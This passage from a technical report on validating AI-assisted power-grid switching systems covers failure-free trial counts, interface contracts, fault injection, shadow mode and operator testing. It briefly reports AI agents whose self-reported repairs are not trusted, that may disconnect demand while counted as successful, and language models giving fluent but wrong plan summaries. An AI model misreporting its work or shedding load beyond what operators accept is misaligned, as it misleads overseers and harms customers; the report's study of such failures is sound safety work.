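The model should refuse some requests, for instance when data are missing, the breaker doesn't exist or no safe plan is possible. The test set should mix these with ordinary requests, and developers should report both how often the model answers when it should refuse and how often it refuses when it should answer. Both rates are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Developers should count a refusal as correct only if it gives the true reason, since an operator needs to respond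 differently to "no safe plan exists" than to "the load data are missing".

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 percent confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

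The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The same rule gave the limit of about 1 in 470 for the 1,416 runs on the Greek grid.

The safety standard IEC 61508 sets bands for the probability that a safety function fails dangerously when it is needed. The rule converts the upper limit of each band into a number of failure-free trials.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed |
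|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Passing the trials would not by itself earn a component the level, because the standard's development requirements still apply.

These bands apply to functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions used more often, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Even level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this on a single system would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. A checker that handles 1,000 switching plans a year would probably fall under these stricter limits.

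A component also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, it still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. After one failure, the total number of trials needed for the same confidence rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. Developers have to decide beforehand whether to allow for a failure, because otherwise they could keep testing until the results met the target. If they fix the fault instead, they have a new component and have to start the trials again.

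Graders that miss failures also increase the number of trials needed. If a grader misses 26 percent of failures at random, showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 100 takes about 405 trials with no detected failures, instead of 300.

The hardest condition to meet is that the trials be independent and representative of real use. Running 100 scenarios 30 times each doesn't amount to 3,000 independent trials, because a component that fails a scenario once may fail it every time. If line A approaches overload 20 times a year, collecting 300 real cases takes 15 years and collecting 3,000 takes 150. A simulator can produce that many cases in an afternoon, but the result then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the real grid.

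A representative test set may contain too few rare events to show that a component handles them reliably. Suppose 1 percent of requests come during severe storms. A set of 3,000 trials would then include about 30 storm trials, which, even with no failures, can show only that the failure probability in storms is below 1 in 10. Running 300 separate storm trials without a failure would lower that limit to 1 in 100, and storms would then add at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure probability. But if the utility has records of only eight severe storms, the 300 trials would be variations on those eight, and the result may not hold for a different storm.

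A count of failure-free trials applies only to the version of the language model that was tested. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each plan, 3,000 trials take 500 hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The supplier may replace the model several times in that period. The rule engine changes only when the utility changes it, so a proof or a long test record for it can stay valid for years.

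## Testing the assembled system

The assembled system needs its own tests, because a utility can't calculate how often the whole system works by multiplying the component scores, even if it has tested every component thoroughly. These tests can start with recorded data and move step by step towards the live control room.

### Why component scores don't give a system score

Suppose the hypothetical switching-plan system helps the operator only if its forecast, diagnosis, draft plan and summary are all correct, and each is correct 95 percent of the time in its own tests. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole system is correct in about 81 percent of cases (0.95⁴). Other assumptions give very different results.

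| Assumption | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| All four stages fail on the same cases | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| No two stages ever fail on the same case | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent errors; a final check rejects four in five wrong results | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Independent errors; a check after each stage corrects four in five errors | 96% | 4% | 0% |
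| Independent errors; the last three stages are right only 85% of the time on the inputs they actually receive | 58% | 42% | 0% |

Correlation between failures can't by itself take the figure below 80 percent, because four stages that each fail in 5 percent of cases can spoil at most 20 percent. The much larger drop in the last row occurs because component tests usually supply clean inputs, whereas in service each stage works from whatever the previous stage sent. It is therefore more useful to measure each stage's accuracy on the previous stage's real output.

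*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of language models that work out value-added tax, treats the accuracy calculated by assuming independent errors only as a reference point. Actual accuracy can be higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when handing work over causes new errors. *Maat* (2026) adds that later stages may treat an early mistake as fact and build an increasingly coherent answer around it. For example, an invented discount becomes an incorrect invoice.

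Passing work from one stage to the next can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split maths problems into stages and varied only whether each stage could see the original problem. One model, gemma-3-12B, solved 79.5 percent of the problems in a single call but 15 percent in a four-stage chain where each stage saw only the previous stage's message. When every stage could also see the original problem, it solved 55.5 percent. The newer gemma-4-12B still lost 37 points when its stages could not see the original.

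A placebo of similar length, with nearly all the words blanked out, recovered none of the loss, so the extra length did not explain the improvement. Much of the loss came from messages that listed the numbers in a problem but left out how they were related. In a three-stage version, telling gemma-3-12B to include "every relationship stated between them" cut its loss from 36.5 points to 7. All 21 models were fairly small, and leading models may well lose less. But even a leading model can't use a condition it never receives, so an interface contract should require the operator's conditions as well as the loads and ratings.

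*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that most failures the pipeline couldn't recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. It also found that pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model working alone.

Running several models in parallel and taking a vote can mask individual errors, but it is hard to show that those errors are independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), where models reported hazard codes for seven chemical substances, the vote masked 36 of 37 failures by single models. Two of the models never failed in the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence that the two models tend not to fail together, because one model's failures all came from one substance and the other's from three. The probability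 that these substances would not overlap by chance was 4 in 7.

### When a better component makes a worse system

Suppose the old forecaster for line A predicted 10 MW too much on average, so the developers raised the highest acceptable forecast from 383.5 to 393.5 MW. At that limit, the chance of exceeding the line's 400 MW rating was the intended 5 percent. A supplier now removes the bias and leaves the standard deviation at 10 MW. The new forecaster is more accurate, but a forecast of 393.5 MW now means a 26 percent chance of overload, because the limit is still set to offset the old bias.

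*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which studied a system that writes captions for images, warned that improving a component's output doesn't guarantee a better system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving a component can make the whole system worse, even after developers retrain the later components.

Their system estimated distances from a pair of camera images and used them to detect cars and pedestrians. A new distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Even after retraining, one car detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new model was better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were.

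The pedestrian result had a different cause. Wu and colleagues scored that task only within 20 metres, where the new distance model was better, but one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, it scored 34.20 with the new distance model and 30.53 with the old one. The repair only returned the detector to about its original score.

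Wu and colleagues describe two components whose errors cancel out, so that correcting one error exposes the other. An upgrade can also do harm by making components too similar. If a utility replaces the weaker of two forecasters with a copy of the stronger one, average accuracy improves, but comparing the two no longer reveals errors.

Later work found similar effects in chains of language models. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) used the best-scoring model at each stage of designing an optical chip. The combination did not raise the overall success rate, and at one stage it did worse than any single model used throughout. Some models wrote output that the next one couldn't match to its template. Bu and colleagues found that showing the original problem to the stage before a handover that lost information made the final answers slightly worse on one benchmark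 for all seven models tested. Showing it to the stage after the handover helped all seven.

A utility should therefore treat every component upgrade as a change to the whole system and rerun the system tests, even when the supplier reports a better benchmark score.

### From interface contracts to a property of the whole

Assume-guarantee reasoning offers a way to draw conclusions about a system without multiplying scores. It uses statements of the form ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩, which mean that component *M* has property *P* as long as the rest of the system satisfies assumption *A*. The simplest argument has three steps:

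1. ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩: the first component has the property if the assumption holds.
2. ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩: the second component makes the assumption hold, whatever happens around it.
3. The two components together therefore have property *P*.

In the running example, *P* could be "no approved plan loads line C above its 300 MW rating". The solver approves a plan only if the forecast flow plus 16.45 MW is at most 300 MW. Its assumption *A* is that the true flow never exceeds the forecast by more than 16.45 MW and that the network layout is current. If *A* holds, no approved plan can overload the line.

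The forecaster can't guarantee that much. If the forecast is too low by more than 16.45 MW for at most 5 percent of approved plans, and the layout is out of date for at most 1 percent, then the property fails for at most 6 percent. Adding the two limits works whether or not the errors are independent, which is an advantage over multiplying.

The limits have to apply to approved plans specifically. A forecast that is too low is more likely to pass the solver's check, so errors may be more common among approved plans than among all forecasts.

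*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the method to autonomous systems in which a neural network interprets images. It separates the controller and a model of the system's motion, which established tools can check, from the sensor and neural network, which are too complex to analyse precisely. The interface between the two parts consists of the system's true state, such as its position, and the network's estimate of that state. Engineers can then analyse the first part on its own and work out what conditions the estimates must meet for the whole system to stay safe.

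This replaces the vague question of whether a network is good enough with a specific one about its estimates. Someone still has to show that the network meets the requirement, and tests can give only statistical evidence that it does. If the system can observe a violation in time, it can also check the requirement at run time.

According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the main difficulty is finding suitable assumptions. Assuming that the forecast is always exact would make the proof easy, but no forecaster is always exact. It is safest to assume nothing about the language model, so that the checks hold for any plan it might write.

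### Five tests, from recordings to live data

Tests of the assembled system should be designed to break the key assumptions identified in the argument. The cheaper and safer tests come first below.

| Test | What it can show | What would stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded events | Whether the system handles real data, with its gaps and delays, in time to help | Useful advice regularly depends on data that the control room didn't have at the time |
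| Run against a simulator or digital twin | What would happen if the operator followed the advice | The simulator can't reproduce metered flows, or approved plans keep overloading lines in it |
| Inject faults at each interface | Which errors the checks stop and which reach the operator | A single credible fault produces an unsafe plan marked "pass", and no practical check would catch it |
| Remove components one at a time | What each component contributes, and what safety depends on | A much simpler version does equally well, or safety depends on the language model behaving well |
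| Run in shadow mode | Delays, false alarms and forecast errors on live data | Live results are much worse than simulated ones and nobody can explain why |

The utility should set its numerical limits before it sees any results, because after years of work a project team can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. After a major fix, testing should start again with the replays, because the system has changed.

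### Replay and simulation

In a replay, the system receives data from a past event in the same order and at the same times as the control room did. The replay must preserve any delays and gaps in the data. Using data corrected during a later investigation would make the test too easy.

A test can accidentally give a system information it would not have in live use. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) had language models predict 2020 wind power. Their best 48-hour result used wind speeds from ERA5, a dataset that reconstructs past weather partly from observations, including ones from the hours being predicted. A live system would have only a weather forecast, so it would probably do worse.

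Famous events may also appear in a language model's training data, so a model that correctly diagnoses the 2003 blackout may be reproducing the official report's findings. Rojas and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by randomly changing the loads and generator settings in standard test networks, because the originals were probably in the models' training data. A utility could also rename the lines and substations and reserve some unpublished events for the final test.

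Once the system recommends something the operators didn't do, a replay can't show what would have followed, but a simulator can. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its own plans in simulation. One agent applies each plan to a separate copy of the network, and another recalculates the flows and voltages. If problems remain, the second agent can undo the changes and request a new plan. The researchers present the work as exploratory and don't claim that it is ready for use.

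The test simulator should use a different network model from the product's, so that the two don't share the same errors.

Rojas and colleagues suggest scoring four things separately: how useful the answer is, whether it stays within physical limits, whether the report matches the calculation and discloses any failure, and how much time and computing the system uses.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a message to see how the rest of the system responds. The hazard analysis lists at least 54 possible deviations to test, found by applying six questions to each of nine groups of messages. Testing each deviation in 20 grid states takes at least 1,080 runs. In one run, for example, testers could replace a load of 80 MW with 0.8 and confirm that the solver rejects the message, the operator sees the reason and the fallback starts in time.

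A rejection for the wrong reason shouldn't count as a success. If the solver rejects the 0.8 only because the timestamp is also old, the units check remains untested. Many of the bad test messages should also be well formed. *Maat* distinguishes valid structure from compliance with the contract, because a message can have every required field and still break a rule about price or authorization.

Faults can also occur together. Testing all 1,431 pairs of the 54 deviations in 20 grid states takes 28,620 runs, which is feasible if the simulator runs unattended. Testers should corrupt shared sources as well as individual messages, because a faulty meter in service would give every component the same wrong value. If they change the reading only on its way to the forecaster, the solver still has the correct value and may expose the error.

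Anomaly detectors also need this kind of test. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on normal data from reference designs for very small reactors, then injected temperature-sensor faults, changes in heat removal and power oscillations. The anomaly score rose during each disturbance and fell afterwards. But four ways of calculating a score from the same neural network gave markedly different results, so the utility has to test the scoring method and alarm threshold it will install.

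### Removing components

Testers can check whether the system needs a component by removing it. For example, they can turn off the causal model and count how many plans get worse. A language model may hide the effect by guessing the missing cause, so testers should also give it a false cause. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes such a test for a system that answers questions from retrieved text. The test replaces the supporting passage with one that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't using the passage.

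How much a component appears to help depends on what else is present. Grosvenor and colleagues tested a language model that operates ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results. When the model had only the user's goal, adding a graph of facts from manuals and tutorials raised its successes from 0 to 37 out of 150. When it already had full information about the program, adding the same graph raised them only from 82 to 93.

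Safeguards that back each other up can look useless when testers remove them one at a time. If the rule engine and solver would both reject a plan that disconnects the hospital, removing either one changes nothing. Testers have to remove both to see what they prevent, and they should do this only in a simulator. Replacing the language model with a simple rule-based program, as in the study of the Greek transmission grid, is also worthwhile because it shows what the utility gains from the model in return for the extra risk.

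### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system receives live data and produces advice, but operators don't see the advice and the system has no control path to the equipment. Engineers compare the advice with what the operators did and with what happened next. This is the first test that includes real network connections, meter faults and the delays that occur on a busy evening.

Six months of forecasts at five-minute intervals would give about 52,000 results to compare with the meters. Neighbouring forecasts share many of their errors, so these results provide much less information than 52,000 independent trials, but they should still reveal a serious bias or a loss of calibration. Data on rare events accumulate far more slowly. At 20 near-overloads a year on line A, six months would give about ten cases. By the reasoning behind the 3/*p* rule, ten cases without a failure show only that the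 failure probability is below about 26 percent.

Nobody carries out the shadow system's plans, so their effects remain unknown. Engineers can calculate the flows for both its plan and the operators' plan, but the results will include the simulator's errors. Cases where the two plans differ are particularly worth studying, because the operators may have had information that the system couldn't access. Shadow mode also can't show whether advice would help or distract people, but tests with crews in simulators can test this.

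### Language models with and without grid solvers

In a July 2026 tutorial, Rojas and colleagues give the clearest comparison of language models working alone with the same models connected to solvers. They propose that a system report a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and it passed an explicit check.

One task was to schedule electric-car charging at a site with a 50 kW limit. Over 20 days of real charging sessions, a conventional solver left an average of 27.8 kWh of requested energy undelivered, because the limit made it impossible to meet every request. Without the solver, GPT-4o left 209.5 kWh undelivered and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 264.6 kWh. When connected to the solver, both models matched its result, which reduced their unmet demand by factors of 7.5 and 9.5 respectively.

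Rojas and colleagues say that matching the solver is expected. The test measures whether the language model can read the request, call the solver and report the result without introducing an error, and it did so on all 20 days. The connected system took about 30 seconds, compared with less than one second for the solver alone. The test also shows that judging schedules by cost alone can be misleading. Sonnet's own schedules cost $62.84 on average, compared with $100.83 for the best possible ones, but only because they delivered less electricity.

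The gap was wide in power-flow calculations too. On a test network with 118 buses, language models alone had an average error of 54 to 99 MW in the flow on each line. With a solver, the average error was at most 0.0025 MW. The reference answers came from the same solver, so this again tests whether the model passed on the numbers correctly.

A harder task was to repair networks after line outages, equipment failures and other problems. An agent based on GPT-4o could examine the network, change it, recalculate the flows and try again for up to 50 rounds. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3 percent, from 497 to 237. The language model alone repaired 3 cases and reduced violations to 475.

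The agent had a solver and could make repeated attempts, while the model working alone had one attempt and no solver. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of the solver from that of repeated attempts. To separate them, researchers would need to give the model several attempts without a solver, or give the agent only one attempt.

The agent also did worse on larger networks, partly because it ran out of rounds. It repaired 8 of 13 cases with 14 buses, 6 of 13 with 30 and 3 of 13 with 57. Newer models might do better, but a real transmission grid can have thousands of buses. The agent was also allowed to reduce load, and the reported measures count violations but not how much demand it disconnected. A network counted as repaired could therefore supply less demand than an operator would accept.

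Rojas and colleagues scored each repair by recalculating the flows and ignored the agent's own report of success. This part of their scoring was sound, and a utility should do the same in every test.

### GURU

In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues at the company MSBAI reported on GURU, a composite system they had built. Learned models propose and rank actions, a symbolic rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a physics solver or another validated tool makes the final decision. The design is similar to that of the switching-plan system.

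The strongest results come from simulations of airflow around aircraft. These simulations divide the surrounding space into a mesh of small cells. The solver then has to converge, meaning its repeated calculations settle on a stable solution. On aircraft shapes the system had not seen, the old version converged in 0.75 percent of cases. The final version converged in 74 of 100 cases, with one attempt each.

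The learned components account for only part of this gain. Replacing the mesh generator with a better conventional one raised the rate to 39 percent, even with randomly chosen settings. Learned settings then raised it to 74 percent. The researchers did not record how many different aircraft shapes the 100 cases included, so the number of independent trials could be much smaller than 100.

In an earlier study of 312 aircraft surfaces, Grosvenor and colleagues removed components and measured the share of the surface where the mesh was fine enough to capture the thin layer of air next to it. Without the symbolic constraints, that share fell by 13 points, from 98 to 85 percent. It fell by 23 points without one learned part and by 18 without another. The study used an older mesh generator, and they haven't repeated it on the current version.

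The 13-point difference is good evidence that the rules improve the meshes, but weak evidence about safety. The symbolic layer contributed least of the three by this measure, but a layer meant to prevent rare disasters might hardly affect average quality. A control-room test should count the unsafe actions that get through with and without the rules.

In another GURU experiment, which simulated teams of aircraft, a later version of the controller raised the share of successful missions from 56.1 to 69.5 percent. The share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. Keeping the aircraft apart was one of the controller's several goals, and no independent check enforced it. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that the later version was not an unconditional improvement in safety.

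GURU's reactor control remains a research target. A simplified controller and an anomaly detector run in simulation. The component that would reject unsafe commands by running about 100 variations of a validated physics model has been designed but not demonstrated. The airflow results can't substitute for that demonstration, because an engineer can rerun a failed airflow calculation and lose only computer time, while a control room may have only one chance to act.

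### How far simulator results carry over

Failures found in a simulator usually carry over to the control room better than success rates do. If the solver accepts 0.8 MW in place of 80 in the simulator, it will do so in the control room, because the same software reads the same message. The advantage of using a solver for calculations should also carry over, since its equations apply to large grids as well as small ones. But the repair rate of 17 in 39 comes from tests on three small networks, with one language model and a particular list of faults, and may not hold elsewhere.

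Simulated trials can show that a system is safe only to the extent that engineers know the simulator is accurate. A plan that is unsafe in reality is either unsafe in the simulator too or wrongly shown there as safe. Suppose the utility runs 3,000 representative simulated trials without a failure, which puts the probability that a plan is unsafe in the simulator below 0.1 percent. Suppose it also compares the simulator with meter readings from 50 representative switching operations and finds no missed overload. This puts the probability that the simulator wrongly shows a plan as safe below only about 6 percent, so the combined limit is also about 6 percent. Another 50 comparisons without a miss would roughly halve that limit, while another million simulated trials would barely change it.

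Simulated faults may also be simpler than real ones. Grosvenor and colleagues say their aircraft simulator can measure how performance declines under controlled faults but doesn't reproduce real radio communications. Its radio jammers stay still, and each lost message is independent of the last. A grid simulator that makes meters fail one at a time, at random, would similarly fail to reproduce a storm that disables a whole substation's communications while several lines disconnect.

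Engineers can check some parts of a simulator against reality. Grosvenor and colleagues compared their reactor-physics code with measurements from HTR-10, a test reactor. The calculated neutron multiplication factor, which shows whether a chain reaction can sustain itself, was 1.01369, against a measured 1.01310. This supports the physics code for similar reactors but doesn't validate a controller that uses it. For a grid, the nearest equivalent is to predict the flows before each planned switching operation and compare them with meter readings afterwards. A utility can start doing this years before it installs any AI, and so learn how far it can trust its simulator's results.

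## Testing the system with its operators

Replays, simulator runs and shadow mode all leave out the operator, who decides whether a switching plan takes effect. An operator can prevent harm by rejecting a bad plan, but may also hesitate over a good one until the line disconnects. Only tests with real crews can show how often each happens.

### Where a tool sits in the control loop

How much of this testing a tool needs depends on who uses its output and how quickly they act on it. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden project on people and technology in nuclear plants, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence a plant's state in real time. The operators are part of this loop. Bye discusses four places where a plant could use AI:

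- Automatic control keeps a quantity such as the level in a tank steady. In one chemical-industry example, a learned controller worked perfectly on a tank that a conventional controller couldn't handle. Engineers can test such a controller for its intended use if they confine its inputs and outputs.
- The safety loop shuts the plant down in an emergency. It relies on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, and Bye doesn't consider it ready for AI.
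- Advice to operators includes filtering alarms, suggesting diagnoses and guiding a crew through a procedure.
- Offline support includes planning maintenance and searching reports of past events. Its users are mostly engineers, who have time to check the results.

The invented switching-plan system gives advice, so it is inside the control loop even though it has no connection to the breakers.

An offline tool enters the loop when its output reaches someone who can act on the plant immediately. Bye's example is a language model that searches reports of past events. An engineer using it to plan improvements may have weeks to check what it finds. If the plant connects the same model to an advisory system in the control room, an operator may act on an answer within minutes, which leaves less time to catch a mistake before it affects the plant. Bye would then treat the model like any other advisory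 system. Offline tools can also cause harm without that connection, because a mistake in maintenance can leave a hidden fault for the operators to deal with later.

Bye also contrasts the 94 percent correct answers that AI engineers talk about with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. If that target applied to each use and every wrong answer were dangerous, the safeguards around the model, including the operator, could let through only about 1 in 60,000 of its errors. If the operator missed 1 in 10 errors, the other safeguards could let through only about 1 in 6,000 of those missed.

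People don't come close to one in a million either. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), participants using a digital nuclear interface made 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25 percent. Some confused nearly identical labels, such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". The count also included hesitation, so not every error would have done harm. But an operator added to an unreliable model is another fallible component, so the assessor has to test the two together.

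### Integrated system validation

Nuclear engineers test a system with its operators using a method called integrated system validation. It aims to show, by measuring performance, that the hardware, software, procedures and staff together support safe operation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) described the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation*. The agency's reviewers now use *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711. In January 2026 the NRC updated its separate guidelines on displays and controls, which still refer to the 2012 document for detailed review procedures.

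The NRC calls for this validation when a modification may change operators' tasks or make them more demanding. A tool that drafts switching plans has operators review plans instead of writing them, so a nuclear plant could hardly argue that such a tool was exempt. A grid company doesn't have to follow NUREG-0711, but could use the same method.

The participants should be people who will do the job, such as licensed operators, rather than trainers or engineers, and they should vary in age and experience. The NRC excludes anyone who belongs to the design organisation, took part in earlier evaluations or was an especially good performer. Crews train until their results stop improving, but they don't rehearse the test scenarios. The people running the validation must have had no part in the design.

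Scenarios should include failures of sensors, alarms, displays and computer-based procedures, as well as heavy workloads, sudden changes in workload and, where possible, fatigue. Some should go beyond what the procedures cover. In one NRC example, a steam generator tube ruptures while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it are out of order, so the crew has to work out the cause from slight changes in pressure and level. The NRC warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, familiar or certain to end well.

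The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays the scenario doesn't require, because they can distract operators. Information should also arrive with the same delays as in the plant. If a switching plan takes four minutes to appear on a busy evening, showing it instantly in the simulator would make the test too easy.

The NRC expects several kinds of measure, and wants the applicant to decide beforehand which ones determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. For the invented system, the utility might choose these:

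| Kind of measure | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Plant state | Highest flow on lines A and C; customers disconnected by mistake | Pass or fail |
| Main task | When the crew orders a workable remedy; steps missed or done wrongly | Pass or fail |
| Work with the interface | Time spent finding the solver's results | Explanation |
| Situation awareness | Answers to questions such as "Which line is closest to its rating?" | Explanation |
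| Workload | Operators' ratings after each scenario | Explanation |

Each pass mark needs a stated basis, such as an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgment. The utility could require that no line exceed its rating, and that crews perform at least as well with the tool as without it, even when its advice is wrong. The NRC expects an applicant to fix any problem that causes a failure before the design can be accepted.

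Research experiments often lack such a standard. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study classed the fastest quarter of recoveries as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor". This works for comparing groups, but a quarter of the recoveries would be "optimal" even if all of them came too late to save the plant.

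The design of their experiment is worth copying, though. It used four equal groups: the first had a basic alarm system, the second had alarms sorted by importance, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had an AI aid as well. Comparing the last two groups shows what the AI adds, whereas comparing the first and fourth would also give the AI credit for better alarms.

Even a perfect result from a few crews is weak evidence. If 12 crews each face one bad plan and all reject it, the chance of a crew accepting it could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The utility can build evidence by testing in stages, as OECD's *Multi-stage validation of nuclear power plant control room designs and modifications* recommends, starting with early versions of the display. But if the design changes between stages, the utility can't simply add the results together.

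### Scenarios that a composite system needs

A conventional display usually fails visibly, by freezing or going blank. A composite system can also keep running while giving bad advice, so it needs additional test scenarios. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists ways that air traffic tools could fail, such as resolving one conflict between aircraft but creating another, or lacking information that the controller has. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) examines each exchange between a controller and a hypothetical runway-scheduling tool. The recommended landing order might keep changing while the controller reads it, or be impossible to understand.

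The utility could use the following scenarios for the switching-plan system:

| Scenario | What happens in the simulator | What a good crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Components disagree | The causal model blames an outage on the parallel line, but the solver's layout shows that line in service | Confirms the line's real state before approving a plan |
| Fluent but wrong summary | The summary states that the hospital keeps its supply, but the third step disconnects it | Reads the steps and rejects the plan |
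| Failure halfway through | The display freezes just after the substation has joined lines A and C | Completes or reverses the transfer without the tool |
| No warning | A stuck meter hides the rising flow on line A | Notices the rise on another instrument |
| Good but unfamiliar advice | A safe plan differs from local habit | Checks the plan and accepts it in time |

The last scenario matters because a crew that rejected everything would pass most of the others. In the first scenario, the crew may phone a technician at the substation, so the tester playing the technician needs a script that includes the true breaker position. If the crew has no way to discover an error, the scenario reveals a flaw in the control room's design but doesn't measure the crew's alertness.

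Testers also have to decide how often the tool should be wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, each participant received nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the tool. They placed the errors in borderline cases, where a real system would be likely to err. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which studied people steering ships away from each other, similarly made the automated advice less reliable in harder cases.

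An error rate of one in four is still far too high for a realistic control-room test. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, a crew would have to work through about 300 plans to see three unsafe ones. A crew that sees three in one afternoon will expect more and look for them. It would be better to hide one or two unsafe plans among many good ones, spread over months of ordinary simulator training.

The share of advice that people accept is a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose an operator and the tool initially disagree in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 80 of them. An operator who always accepts the tool's advice is right 80 times but abandons 20 correct judgments that could have stopped a bad plan. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) therefore measures separately how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own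 correct judgment. Both measures require people to record a decision before they see the advice. This may make them think harder than they would at work, so some trials should omit this step.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The clearest figures on how wrong advice affects professionals come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

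| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The percentages won't transfer to a grid control room, where operators work in crews and can see whether a line is heating up. But the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that expertise protects people from bad advice.

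There is less evidence from process control. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde control room. Their aid was a composite system that combined a probabilistic model of causes and decisions, built from expert knowledge and physical equations, with a model trained by reinforcement learning. People who had the aid performed better and reported less workload. The effect on situation awareness is unclear, because Abbas and colleagues report an increase in the abstract but warn in the introduction of a possible decrease and of over-reliance. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which a nuclear decision aid cut errors by 25 percent among 32 graduate students. Both experiments compared performance with and without an aid, so neither isolates the effect of wrong advice.

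For power grids, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examined well-formed but wrong explanations from a language model. The researchers compared the explanations with the true state of the system but ran no tests with operators. They acknowledge that much of their argument depends on the untested assumption that such explanations would mislead an operator.

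Air traffic studies have tested professionals, but mainly on whether they accept advice. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli had 34 controllers use an AI aid to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and found that acceptance depended on how closely the advice matched each controller's own style. A personalised tool could be popular without being safer, because controllers are probably least likely to question a mistake that resembles their own habits.

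### Whether explanations and displayed confidence help

An explanation improves safety only if it helps people tell good advice from bad, and many explanations just make advice more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* similarly reports that 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals deferred more to the AI when it gave a narrative explanation, even when its decision was incorrect.

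In a thesis based partly on experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people relied too much on AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. Explanations that listed the most important inputs did not solve the problem. This is a concern for control rooms, where operators would use the same tool for years and need it most in difficult cases.

Experiments disagree about whether showing people the AI's confidence helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which tested lay people, text explanations had no significant effect on how well people judged when to rely on the AI, but displaying its confidence helped. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found the opposite. Novices managing uncrewed vehicles used the automation more accurately when they could see the basis for its advice, but displaying its confidence made no difference. *Effect of ATC Automation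 Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* found no significant difference in acceptance or workload between two ways of presenting the automation's reasoning, but it had only 16 participants in two groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

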